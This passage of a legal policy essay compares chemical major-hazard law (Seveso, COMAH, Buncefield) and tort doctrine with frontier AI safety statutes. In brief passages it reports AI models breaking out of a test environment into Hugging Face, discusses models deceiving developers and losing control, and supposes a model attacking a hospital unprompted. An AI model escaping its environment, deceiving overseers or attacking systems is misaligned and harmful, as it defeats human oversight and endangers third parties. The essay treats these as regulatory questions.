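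Public authorities have several duties. The operator writes an emergency plan for inside the works, and the authorities have two years from receiving the necessary information to write one for the surrounding area. They can decide that no external plan is necessary, but must give reasons. Planning authorities must aim in the long term to keep appropriate distances between dangerous sites and homes, and must consider the risk before they allow new housing nearby. Regulators must identify neighbouring plants where an accident at one could set off an accident at another, and the operators of those plants must exchange information.

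Basic information about every site must be permanently available to the public, including online. Residents, schools and hospitals near an upper-tier site must also receive clear instructions on what to do in an accident. Anyone can ask for the safety report, although the regulator may remove confidential parts.

After an inspection, the regulator has four months to tell the operator what it needs to correct. If the inspector finds an important breach, another inspection must follow within six months. The regulator must prohibit the use of a site, or part of it, if the measures against major accidents are seriously deficient. It may also do so if the operator has not submitted the required documents on time. The operator can appeal. Each member state sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

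After an accident, the operator must inform the regulator as soon as practicable and explain how it will prevent another. The member state must report serious cases to the Commission within a year so that other countries can learn from them. One death is enough to require such a report, as is €2 million of damage on the site, €500,000 of damage outside it, or a release of 5% of the upper-tier threshold (1.25 tonnes for chlorine). These figures are far below the 50 deaths or serious injuries in Anthropic's proposal for AI, but they determine only which accidents countries must report, not when an operator's duties begin.

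### The accident record

The European Commission's latest review, *The implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), covers 2019 to 2022. It lists 11,059 sites in 2022, about 43% of them in the upper tier. The accompanying announcement, the Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), gives an average of under 22 major accidents a year. The average between 2005 and 2022 was below 30.

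The figure of 22 a year is probably too high for major accidents as the directive defines them. It appears to come from dividing all 87 published events by four years. Only 62 of those events were major accidents, or between 15 and 16 a year. Most of the others were near misses that countries reported because others could learn from them.

The count is too low in another respect, because it leaves out accidents still under investigation. Reports typically reach the database between six months and two years after the event. The review lists 24 major accidents for 2021 and only six for 2022, and late reporting may explain most of that fall. Its figures for deaths are also inconsistent. The text gives 40 over the four years, but the yearly figures add up to 24 and include none for 2021, although an explosion at a waste-disposal plant in Leverkusen, Germany, killed seven people in July of that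 year.

The Commission nevertheless describes the data as evidence that the directive contributes significantly to the low frequency of major accidents. That may be true, but these data are not enough to establish it. The pandemic disrupted industry during these years, and Britain, which had about 8% of the EU's Seveso sites in 2018, left the Union. Plants have also acquired better equipment, and their operators have duties under other safety laws. To isolate the directive's effect, researchers would need to know how often accidents would have happened without it. A comparison with similar plants just below the thresholds might help, but the reporting duty covers only accidents at Seveso sites.

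Earlier official evidence was also mixed. The preamble to Directive 2012/18/EU says that the 1996 directive made accidents less likely and less harmful, but also that the rate of major accidents had remained stable. A stable rate could be an achievement if dangers were growing, but it does not show a reduction. A 2008 study for the Commission concluded that the rules had improved safety with little harm to competitiveness. It relied on the views of affected companies in eight countries, as Farmer notes, which are weaker evidence than a measured fall in accidents.

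The records are better evidence of whether companies and authorities carry out their duties. In 2002, 20 years after the first directive, only about a third of upper-tier sites had an external emergency plan. By 2008, 91% did. In the latest review, 96% had either a plan or official permission not to have one. The EU's Court of Justice added to the pressure in 2009 by ruling that Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg had failed in their duties on emergency planning.

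Authorities have been less diligent about testing the plans. In 2022, 21% of external plans had gone more than three years without a test. Member states mostly blamed the pandemic, but some also cited a lack of staff or money. Authorities inspected 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, compared with 69% in the previous review period and about the same proportion in 2005. The remaining sites may still comply, because the directive allows a different interval where the regulator has systematically assessed the hazards. The proportion of lower-tier sites inspected at least every three years rose from 65% to 86%.

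Over the four years, nine member states prohibited 67 establishments, or 0.6% of all sites, from operating because of serious deficiencies. The Commission does not explain why the other 18 countries reported no prohibitions. Their sites may have been safer or their regulators more lenient.

### What the directive leaves to liability law

The directive gives victims no claim, so an injured neighbour has to sue under national law. It also does not require operators to carry insurance. It provides only that the Commission "may examine" whether legislation should deal with operators' financial responsibility for major accidents.

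The EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 fills part of this gap. It covers damage to protected species and habitats, to water, and to land where contamination creates a significant risk to human health. Operators of listed hazardous activities, which include handling many dangerous chemicals, must repair such damage at their own expense even if they were not at fault. A public authority can order the work, or have it done and recover the cost from the operator.

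Member states may, however, excuse a careful operator from the cost if its emissions complied with a permit, or if scientific knowledge at the time gave no reason to expect the damage. They must encourage a market in insurance for these liabilities, but the directive does not require operators to buy it.

This law gives private victims no right to compensation for environmental damage, and it does not apply to personal injury or damage to private property. Neighbours and environmental groups can ask the authority to act and can challenge a refusal. After a chlorine leak, for example, the operator might have to restore a poisoned river under EU law, but people who inhaled the gas would have to seek compensation in their own country's courts.

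### General duties below the thresholds

Britain implements Seveso through its Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), which it has kept since leaving the EU. They add to the duties in the 1974 Act, so a works with nine tonnes of chlorine, too little for COMAH to apply, must still protect its workers and neighbours so far as is reasonably practicable. COMAH's main duty, to take "all measures necessary", sounds stricter than the Act's, but HSE treats it as a requirement to reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

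The United States combines the two kinds of duty in a single provision, section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990. Under the general duty, anyone who produces, handles or stores extremely hazardous substances, in any quantity, must identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe facility, and minimise the consequences of any release.

The second part of the provision applies only to listed substances above set quantities. Operators must submit a risk management plan to the Environmental Protection Agency, with an analysis of the worst possible release, a five-year accident history, a prevention programme and emergency arrangements. The threshold is 2,500 pounds (about 1.1 tonnes) for chlorine and 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) for anhydrous ammonia. A plant could therefore need a plan in the United States even if it held far too little to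 fall under Seveso. Like the Seveso directive, section 112(r) gives victims no claim for injury or property damage.

An accident in Texas shows the weakness of relying on a list. In 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West set off ammonium nitrate, and the explosion killed 15 people. The company had filed a risk management plan for its ammonia, but ammonium nitrate was not on the list of substances that required one. A general duty can apply to a danger the regulator never listed, but it doesn't oblige the company to send anybody a plan, so an inspector may not learn of the danger until after an accident.

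### Buncefield

Both kinds of British law, along with tort law, applied to the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, north of London, on 11 December 2005. *Buncefield*, published by the Competent Authority for major hazards (HSE and the Environment Agency), describes the causes. All three of the depot's operating sites were in the upper tier under COMAH.

On the Saturday evening, a pipeline began to deliver petrol into a tank that could hold six million litres. At 3.05 the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck. The three ordinary alarms all depended on that gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the petrol rose too high, but it did not work because the contractor had installed it without the padlock needed to hold its test lever in position. The contractor's staff thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering.

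Petrol started to overflow at 5.37. More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after six o'clock, probably because of a spark from a fire pump. The explosion and the five-day fire that followed damaged homes and businesses and injured more than 40 people, but nobody died. The sentencing judge thought that tens or even hundreds of people might have been killed on a working day, according to SHP's *£5.3m fine for Buncefield devastation*.

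The investigators found no new lesson about how to prevent a major accident. The gauge had stuck intermittently since August, and neither the managers nor the contractor had responded effectively. Staff had too little information about incoming fuel and were under pressure from its growing volume. The safety management system had passed independent audits, although it was deficient and staff did not follow it properly. The explosion, however, was far more powerful than anyone could reasonably have anticipated from the knowledge of the time, so even a company that prepared its safety report conscientiously would probably have underestimated the consequences. It could still have prevented the explosion by keeping its tank from overflowing, which did not require predicting the explosion's force.

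Prosecutors relied on both the 1974 Act and COMAH. The oil company Total, which managed the site day to day, pleaded guilty to failing to protect its employees and the public under the 1974 Act. The other two large defendants were Hertfordshire Oil Storage, a joint venture between Total and Chevron, and British Pipeline Agency, which belonged to BP and Shell. Both were convicted of failing to prevent major accidents (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Oil companies fined for Buncefield explosion*). COMAH places its duties on operators, so it was little use against the two firms that had designed and fitted the switch. The general duties in the 1974 Act cover such suppliers, and both firms were convicted.

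The July 2010 sentences totalled almost £10 million in fines and costs. The amounts below come from the BBC's *Firms ordered to pay almost £10m over Buncefield blast* and The Independent (2010).

| Company | Role | Fine | Prosecution costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Managed the site where the tank overflowed | £3.6 million | £2.6 million |
| Hertfordshire Oil Storage | Joint venture responsible for that site | £1.45 million | £1 million |
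| British Pipeline Agency | Ran the neighbouring tank farm | £300,000 | £480,000 |
| TAV Engineering | Designed and supplied the switch | £1,500 including costs | |
| Motherwell Control Systems | Installed the switch | £1,500 including costs | |

Total's fine and costs were about 0.3% of the £2.18 billion profit it reported for the first quarter of that year. A critic quoted by The Independent called the penalty a drop in the ocean and doubted it would encourage managers to prevent another accident.

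The civil claims were much larger than the fines. In *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (2009), the High Court held that companies in the Total group had controlled the filling of the tank and were liable for their employees' carelessness. Total had argued that the joint venture was in charge, which would have made Chevron pay part of the damages. Total lost its appeal in March 2010. By then estimates of the damages had reached £750 million, according to Process Engineering's *Total loses out twice in Buncefield High Court appeal*, or about 140 times the fines on all five companies combined.

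The appeal also helped Shell, which had claimed the profits it lost while it could not supply fuel, reportedly £100 million. The High Court had rejected that claim because of the rule against compensation for purely financial loss. The Court of Appeal allowed it because Shell had an interest in the damaged pipelines and tanks. A business that had lost trade but had no interest in any damaged property would have found it much harder to recover its losses.

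For a large company, the main financial reason to prevent such an accident was therefore the prospect of civil claims, but that did not prevent this one. The judge blamed slackness, inefficiency and complacency, and managers who don't believe an accident will happen have little reason to worry about paying damages. We can't tell from Buncefield how many other accidents the threat of fines or damages prevented, because accidents that don't happen aren't reported.

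Most of the claimants were insured, according to The Independent's *Total liable for Buncefield fire, court rules*, so much of the money probably reimbursed their insurers. Total could afford to pay. A small independent company with a single tank farm could have caused the same explosion without being able to pay the damages, and neither COMAH nor the Seveso directive would have required it to carry insurance.

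## Safety duties for AI developers built on these two models

The EU's AI Act and recent statutes in California, New York and Illinois follow the major-hazard pattern. A developer that crosses a threshold must plan against very large harms, explain its plans to the public or a regulator, and report serious incidents. The EU duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models powerful enough to affect society at large. They took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

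California was the first US state to act, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027 (final terms explained in Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar, except that Illinois also requires audits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that together they bring US regulation closer to the EU's.

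### How the Seveso steps carry over

The AI Act requires developers of these models, in general terms, to evaluate each model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 supplies the detail, and a company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act.

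| Seveso step | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁵ operations in training creates a presumption; the Commission can also designate models | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties also depend on annual revenue above $500 million |
| Notification | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold | Ownership and contact details in New York and Illinois; none in California |
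| Prevention policy | Safety framework, sent to the regulator | Published safety framework |
| Safety report | Model report, sent to the regulator by the time of release | Published summary of risk assessments by the time of release |
| Regulator's conclusions before operation | Not required | Not required |
| Routine inspection | No fixed schedule, but a power to evaluate models | None; yearly private audit in Illinois from 2028 |
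| External emergency plan | None | None |
| Accident report | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Prohibition | Power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No power to block a model as unsafe |

The written framework is the closest match. In California, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

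The framework has less legal force than its Seveso counterpart, however. A chemical operator must take all necessary measures, regardless of its own policy, whereas the state laws mainly require a developer to describe its approach and then keep to it. This gives developers a reason to promise little, because one that promises a month of outside testing and allows only a week breaks the law, while one that promises and allows a week does not.

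John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good argument against detailed rules, but the 1974 Act shows that a legislature can require a result without them. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it created no corresponding duty.

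Incident reporting is less strict than it looks. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese outlet Yicai).

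SB 53 might not have produced a report either. Short of a catastrophe, the law requires a report on a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody must be reported only if the model also deceived its own developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. Seveso authorities, by contrast, also share reports of some near misses. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing laws such as SB 53, concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

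### Assessment, inspection and prohibition

None of the four AI laws requires a regulator to review a safety report before a model is released, as Seveso does before a plant starts up. An EU developer that follows the Code sends its model report to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer.

The EU has strong powers to intervene. The AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order changes. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit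 Modell-Rückruf* that recall is the Act's most severe remedy and that the Commission had not publicly raised it over specific incidents before.

Whether the AI Office can use these powers well depends on its staff. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three weeks later, the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Thirty-six people may be enough, since only a few companies train such models and the Office doesn't have thousands of sites to visit. But developers replace their models much more often than chemical companies rebuild their plants, and the Act sets no timetable for inspections.

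New York considered a rule closer to Seveso's power of prohibition. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her objection resembles the complaint that "reasonably practicable" is too vague. Amendments brought the bill into line with California's law, but the final law does create an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further reporting rules.

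The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the Senate passed, requires each large developer to hire an independent private auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how well its internal controls work.

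Such an audit could expose a developer that ignores its own framework. It would be less likely to show that the framework itself is inadequate, because the auditor doesn't have to decide whether any model is safe. Buncefield's safety management system had passed independent audits despite being deficient.

The state penalties are also much lower than the EU's, which could reach $300 million for a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and California allows up to $1 million per violation. In each state the attorney general sues for these penalties. Agencies in New York and Illinois can also impose penalties of $1,000 a day on a large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for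 breach of the statute, though Illinois preserves claims under other law, much as section 47 of the British Act does.

### Training compute and tonnes of chlorine

Seveso's thresholds work reasonably well because toxicity is a property of the substance, so twenty tonnes of chlorine contain twice as much poison as ten. The AI laws instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute contributes to a model's abilities, but it doesn't directly measure what the model can do or how well its safeguards work.

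Compute is a practical proxy for danger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and very large training runs need expensive hardware that is hard to hide. Larger runs have also tended to produce more capable models. Testing a model's abilities would measure the danger more directly, but nobody can do that until the model exists, and the result depends on the testers' skill. Under SB 53, California officials reviewing the law's definitions are supposed to consider whether a developer can apply them in advance and whether outsiders can verify the result.

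But the relationship between compute and ability changes over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would need about 6 × 10²⁴ four years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on a problem or by running many copies together, and the state laws do not count that compute.

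The state laws also have no equivalent of Seveso's addition rule, which combines different substances on one site. They add a model's original training to any later refinement, but they don't combine separate models, so a developer could have several just below the threshold and owe no duties under these laws.

The EU uses compute more flexibly. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to have systemic risk, and the Commission can designate other models on different grounds. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) lists the criteria, which include the size and quality of the training data, performance in tests, autonomy, and whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The Commission can therefore designate a dangerous model that took little compute to train, if it finds out about the model.

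The revenue threshold in the state laws has even less to do with danger. New York's original statute based its threshold on the cost of computing power, but lawmakers agreed to replace that with revenue of $500 million, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). In California, a start-up with little income and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a framework for catastrophic risks. Under Seveso, a company that keeps 25 tonnes of chlorine has the same duties whatever its income. The revenue test spares small firms an expensive duty, but those firms are also the least likely to be able to pay for a disaster.

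In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively benign models.

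In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) objects more broadly that every industry that applies AI creates its own risks, and that frontier developers cannot manage them all. A hospital could harm patients with a badly chosen model of any size. Training compute is therefore a sensible way to decide which models to examine more closely, but a poor guide to how much protection each one needs.

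### Safety cases for AI

A developer that has to justify releasing a particular model could write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and a Seveso safety report serves a similar purpose. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. None of the four AI laws uses the term, but the EU Code has a similar requirement that a model report explain why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable.

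*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a safety case from a framework. A framework is a company's policy for all its models, in which it might promise extra safeguards once a model passes a certain test of biological knowledge. A safety case concerns one model and has to show why a model that fails the test is safe enough to release. The reviewer starts by assuming the model is unsafe.

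Their illustrative case treats the risk as unacceptable if the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million a year or more. HSE's criterion for major industrial sites is 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people. If that limit fell in proportion as the number of deaths rose, it would be 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths, so the AI limit is 100 times stricter.

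Confirming such a low probability by observation would take tens of millions of years, so the illustrative case rests on the claim that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Experts define dangerous abilities, and testers check that the model lacks them. The developer leaves a margin for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and must write a new case when that margin runs out.

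This argument fails once a model acquires the dangerous ability, as has already happened with cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to provide reliable assurance that much more dangerous systems are safe.

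The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but little of its method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the case early in development and revise it until they retire the system, whereas AI safety cases mostly concern tests on a finished model. Engineers make an aircraft safe by reducing risk at each stage of design, not just by testing the finished aircraft. An equivalent case for AI would also cover earlier choices, such as whether to change the training process to limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

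Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. In one published example, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is sufficient. They warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to confirm a decision it has already made.

Much of this criticism is sound, but AI developers can't simply copy the engineers' methods. They can't predict a model's behaviour from its training nearly as well as an engine designer can calculate how a blade will behave under stress, so they have to rely more on tests of the finished model. Buhl and colleagues also report that practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence for this and that critics think they give a false sense of assurance.

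### The general duty moves online

The other pattern, a general safety duty, has already spread from British workplaces to a digital industry. From 2018 Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, worked with the Carnegie UK Trust to propose a statutory duty of care for social media companies. Their proposal drew on the 1974 Act. A company would have to identify the harms its service could cause and take reasonable steps against them, and a regulator would enforce the duty. Because the duty was broad, it would not need rewriting for each new feature. The government adopted the idea in a 2019 white paper.

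The Online Safety Act 2023 is much more detailed than that proposal. Parliament replaced the single duty with separate ones on matters such as illegal content and the protection of children. Companies must assess the risks and take "proportionate" measures. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice, and a company that follows the measures they recommend is treated as complying. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

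One reason for the added detail was free speech. Nobody wants a machine left unguarded for its own sake, but a post that harms one reader may be valuable to another, and critics feared that companies under a vague duty would delete lawful material. A general duty on AI developers would raise the same problem, because much of what their models produce is text. What counts as proportionate under the Online Safety Act also depends partly on a company's size and capacity, whereas under the 1974 Act an employer cannot excuse a missing precaution by pleading lack of money.

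The 1974 Act already applies to AI at work. HSE says in a statement of its regulatory approach that the Act's goals apply whatever technology an employer uses. An employer that lets an AI system direct forklift trucks in a warehouse must assess the risks, including cyberattacks, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also oversees the use of AI in the design and supply of workplace machinery.

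HSE's statement does not set out a role for it in supervising frontier models as such. The wording of section 3 might cover a British developer whose business exposes strangers to risk, but a court would have to decide how far the section extends. A chatbot for home use would generally fall outside the supplier's duty in section 6.

### SB 1047 and reasonable care

California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have combined the two patterns. Like a major-hazard regime, it covered only catastrophic harms from models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. For those models it set an open-ended standard, as a general safety duty does. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable such harm, and take "reasonable care" to implement appropriate safeguards. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. An earlier version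 required "reasonable assurance" of safety, which sounded closer to a guarantee.

Reasonable care, the standard of negligence law, is less demanding than "reasonably practicable", and the state would have had to prove that the developer had failed to take it. But a developer could not have met the standard just by copying its competitors. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a US court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

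Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, and that the bill didn't take into account whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. These objections were mainly about the threshold, yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept a threshold based on compute and left out the duty of reasonable care.

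### "Reasonably practicable" before a model release

Suppose a legislature applied the British standard to the release of frontier models. A developer's tests suggest that a new model might help someone build a biological weapon that could kill 1,000 people. A filter that blocks dangerous requests would cost £1 million a year. At HSE's current value of £2,264,000 per death, the harm would be about £2.3 billion. The table uses a disproportion factor of 10 because the consequences are so severe. The other inputs are invented, but experts could easily disagree this widely.

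| | Pessimistic estimate | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an attack in a year, without the filter | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Share of attacks the filter would stop | 90% | 20% |
| Expected harm prevented each year | £2.04 million | £453 |
| Expected harm multiplied by 10 | £20.4 million | About £4,500 |

The calculation can't settle whether the developer must install the filter, because the answer depends too heavily on which estimate is used. On the pessimistic estimate, the developer would have to install the filter even if it cost 20 times as much, while on the optimistic one it costs over 200 times more than the law could require the developer to spend.

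The 1974 Act still offers some guidance, because the defendant has to prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable. A developer that left out the filter could not easily prove this with estimates so far apart, so its ignorance would count against it. Taken to an extreme, this reasoning might forbid almost any release, since nobody can rule out every disaster. Lord Hope limited the duty to material risks in *Chargot*, but judges would have to decide which AI risks are material and which are fanciful.

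Some precautions are easy to justify without precise estimates of risk. A developer can release a model to a small group first, give outside experts time to test it, watch for misuse, and host it on its own servers so that the developer can withdraw the model. These steps reduce harm under a wide range of assumptions and produce better estimates for the next decision. A duty like the one in section 6 would oblige the developer to research unknown risks, so failing to look for them would not protect it from liability.

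Delay is harder to assess. Two extra months of testing would mostly postpone a developer's income, which HSE would not count as a cost, though the developer might reply that it would permanently lose customers to competitors. A delay could also deprive the public of benefits such as new medicines. The test in *Edwards* weighs the risk against the owner's sacrifice, so it gives little guidance on how to count these losses to the public.

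The standard is useful even though it is uncertain at the outset, because it tightens as knowledge grows. If a year of records showed that filters stop most dangerous requests at little cost, other developers would probably adopt them. Filters would then become good practice, and a developer without one would struggle to defend itself, even though the legislation had not changed. HSE similarly hopes that benchmarks for AI at work will mature until AI risk "is no longer novel" and employers manage it like any other.

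Gathering this knowledge will be difficult, however. Ziosi and colleagues see producing evidence for future policy as a main purpose of SB 53, but the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident will leave out many useful warnings. Catastrophes are also too rare for us to learn much by counting them. Even with better knowledge, a stricter standard can't always be applied to models that are already in use. A chemical works can fit a better valve next year, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a better filter. But a developer that has published the model's weights can't add a filter to other people's copies, so it would have to get the precautions right before release, when it knows least about the risks.

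## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and whether frontier AI qualifies

When nobody knows which precautions to require, the law can instead make the developer pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Common-law judges have imposed this kind of liability for some dangerous activities since *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868).

John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded a nearby coal mine belonging to Thomas Fletcher's business. Rylands had to pay, even though he had not been careless himself and was not legally responsible for the carelessness of independent contractors. Mr Justice Blackburn held that a person who brings onto land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it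 in at their peril. The House of Lords upheld the decision, and Lord Cairns confined the rule to a "non-natural" use of land.

### How the English rule shrank

Later judges kept the rule but narrowed it greatly. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), an exploding shell injured an inspector inside a munitions factory. Her claim failed because nothing had escaped from the premises.

*Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994) concerned a tannery that had spilled small amounts of solvent on its floor for years. The solvent seeped through the ground to a borehole 1.3 miles away, and the water company spent nearly £1 million on a new supply. The House of Lords rejected the company's claim because nobody at the time of the spills could reasonably have foreseen that the solvent would contaminate the water. Lord Goff added that Parliament, rather than the courts, should generally decide which high-risk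 operations deserve strict liability, since a statute can define them precisely.

In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), water leaking from a council's pipe to a block of flats washed away an embankment and left a gas main unsupported. The House of Lords held that the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* covers only exceptional dangers from an extraordinary use of land, and that piping water to the flats met neither condition. Lord Hoffmann remarked that the lawyers had found no reported case since the Second World War in which a claimant had won under the rule. The judges declined to abolish the rule, although Australia's highest court had merged it into negligence in 1994.

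A claim over an AI model would almost certainly fail under what remains of the English rule, which protects land against things that escape from other land. *Transco* confirmed that the rule gives no damages for personal injury.

### The American tests

American courts took the idea further. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of case law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Most courts use the test in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* of 1977, according to Renee Henson, a law professor at the University of Missouri, in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024). Section 520 lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

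- a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings
- the likelihood that the harm will be great
- the inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care
- the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage
- the inappropriateness of the activity to the place
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The judge weighs these together. A claimant doesn't need all six, but one alone is not normally enough.

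Under the shorter test in the *Restatement (Third)* of 2010, a claimant must show that the activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that the activity is not in common usage. The activity's value to the community is no longer a separate factor.

A strict liability claim can fail even when the substance is plainly dangerous, as in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990), decided by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit. A tank car leaked between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid, in a freight yard in the Chicago suburbs, and about 3,000 people had to leave the area, according to trial judge James Moran's *Memorandum and Order*. The railway company that ran the yard spent about $981,000 on the clean-up, according to the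 Northern District of Illinois' *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), and sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical.

Moran ruled for the railway. According to ELR's case digest, *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), he relied partly on how close the yard was to homes and partly on how serious a spill would be, even if one was unlikely.

On appeal, Judge Richard Posner reasoned that if people can prevent a type of accident by being careful, negligence law works and courts don't need a stricter rule. The acrylonitrile had leaked because somebody failed to maintain or inspect the car properly, not because the chemical had eaten through its tank. Posner also doubted that shippers could sensibly send such chemicals around cities, because railway lines meet there. Abnormal danger, he wrote, is "a property not of substances, but of activities",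 and the manufacturer's activity was shipping. The court reversed the ruling and left the railway to pursue its negligence claim.

A claimant therefore could not win against an AI developer just by proving that a model has dangerous abilities. The claimant would have to prove that what the developer does with the model is dangerous.

### A frontier model under the six factors

Suppose a frontier model with strong hacking abilities shuts down a hospital's computers and patients die. The developer had tested and safeguarded the model as well as its competitors do theirs. The patients' families argue that training and releasing such a model is abnormally dangerous.

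If the judge began where Posner did, the families would have good evidence that care does not remove the risk. Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that guardrails on these models are bound to be imperfect, because the models are complex, their behaviour varies and users can type anything. The developer could reply that testing, monitoring and restricted access reduce the danger. But under the Second Restatement the families need to show that a serious risk remains after all reasonable precautions, not that no conceivable precaution would have worked.

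The Third Restatement is less favourable to the families. Its test covers the risk that remains when all actors take reasonable care, and those actors presumably include the people who use the model. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is not taking reasonable care, so on that reading deliberate misuse would not count towards the danger. The families could then succeed only if the model had attacked the hospital without anyone asking it to.

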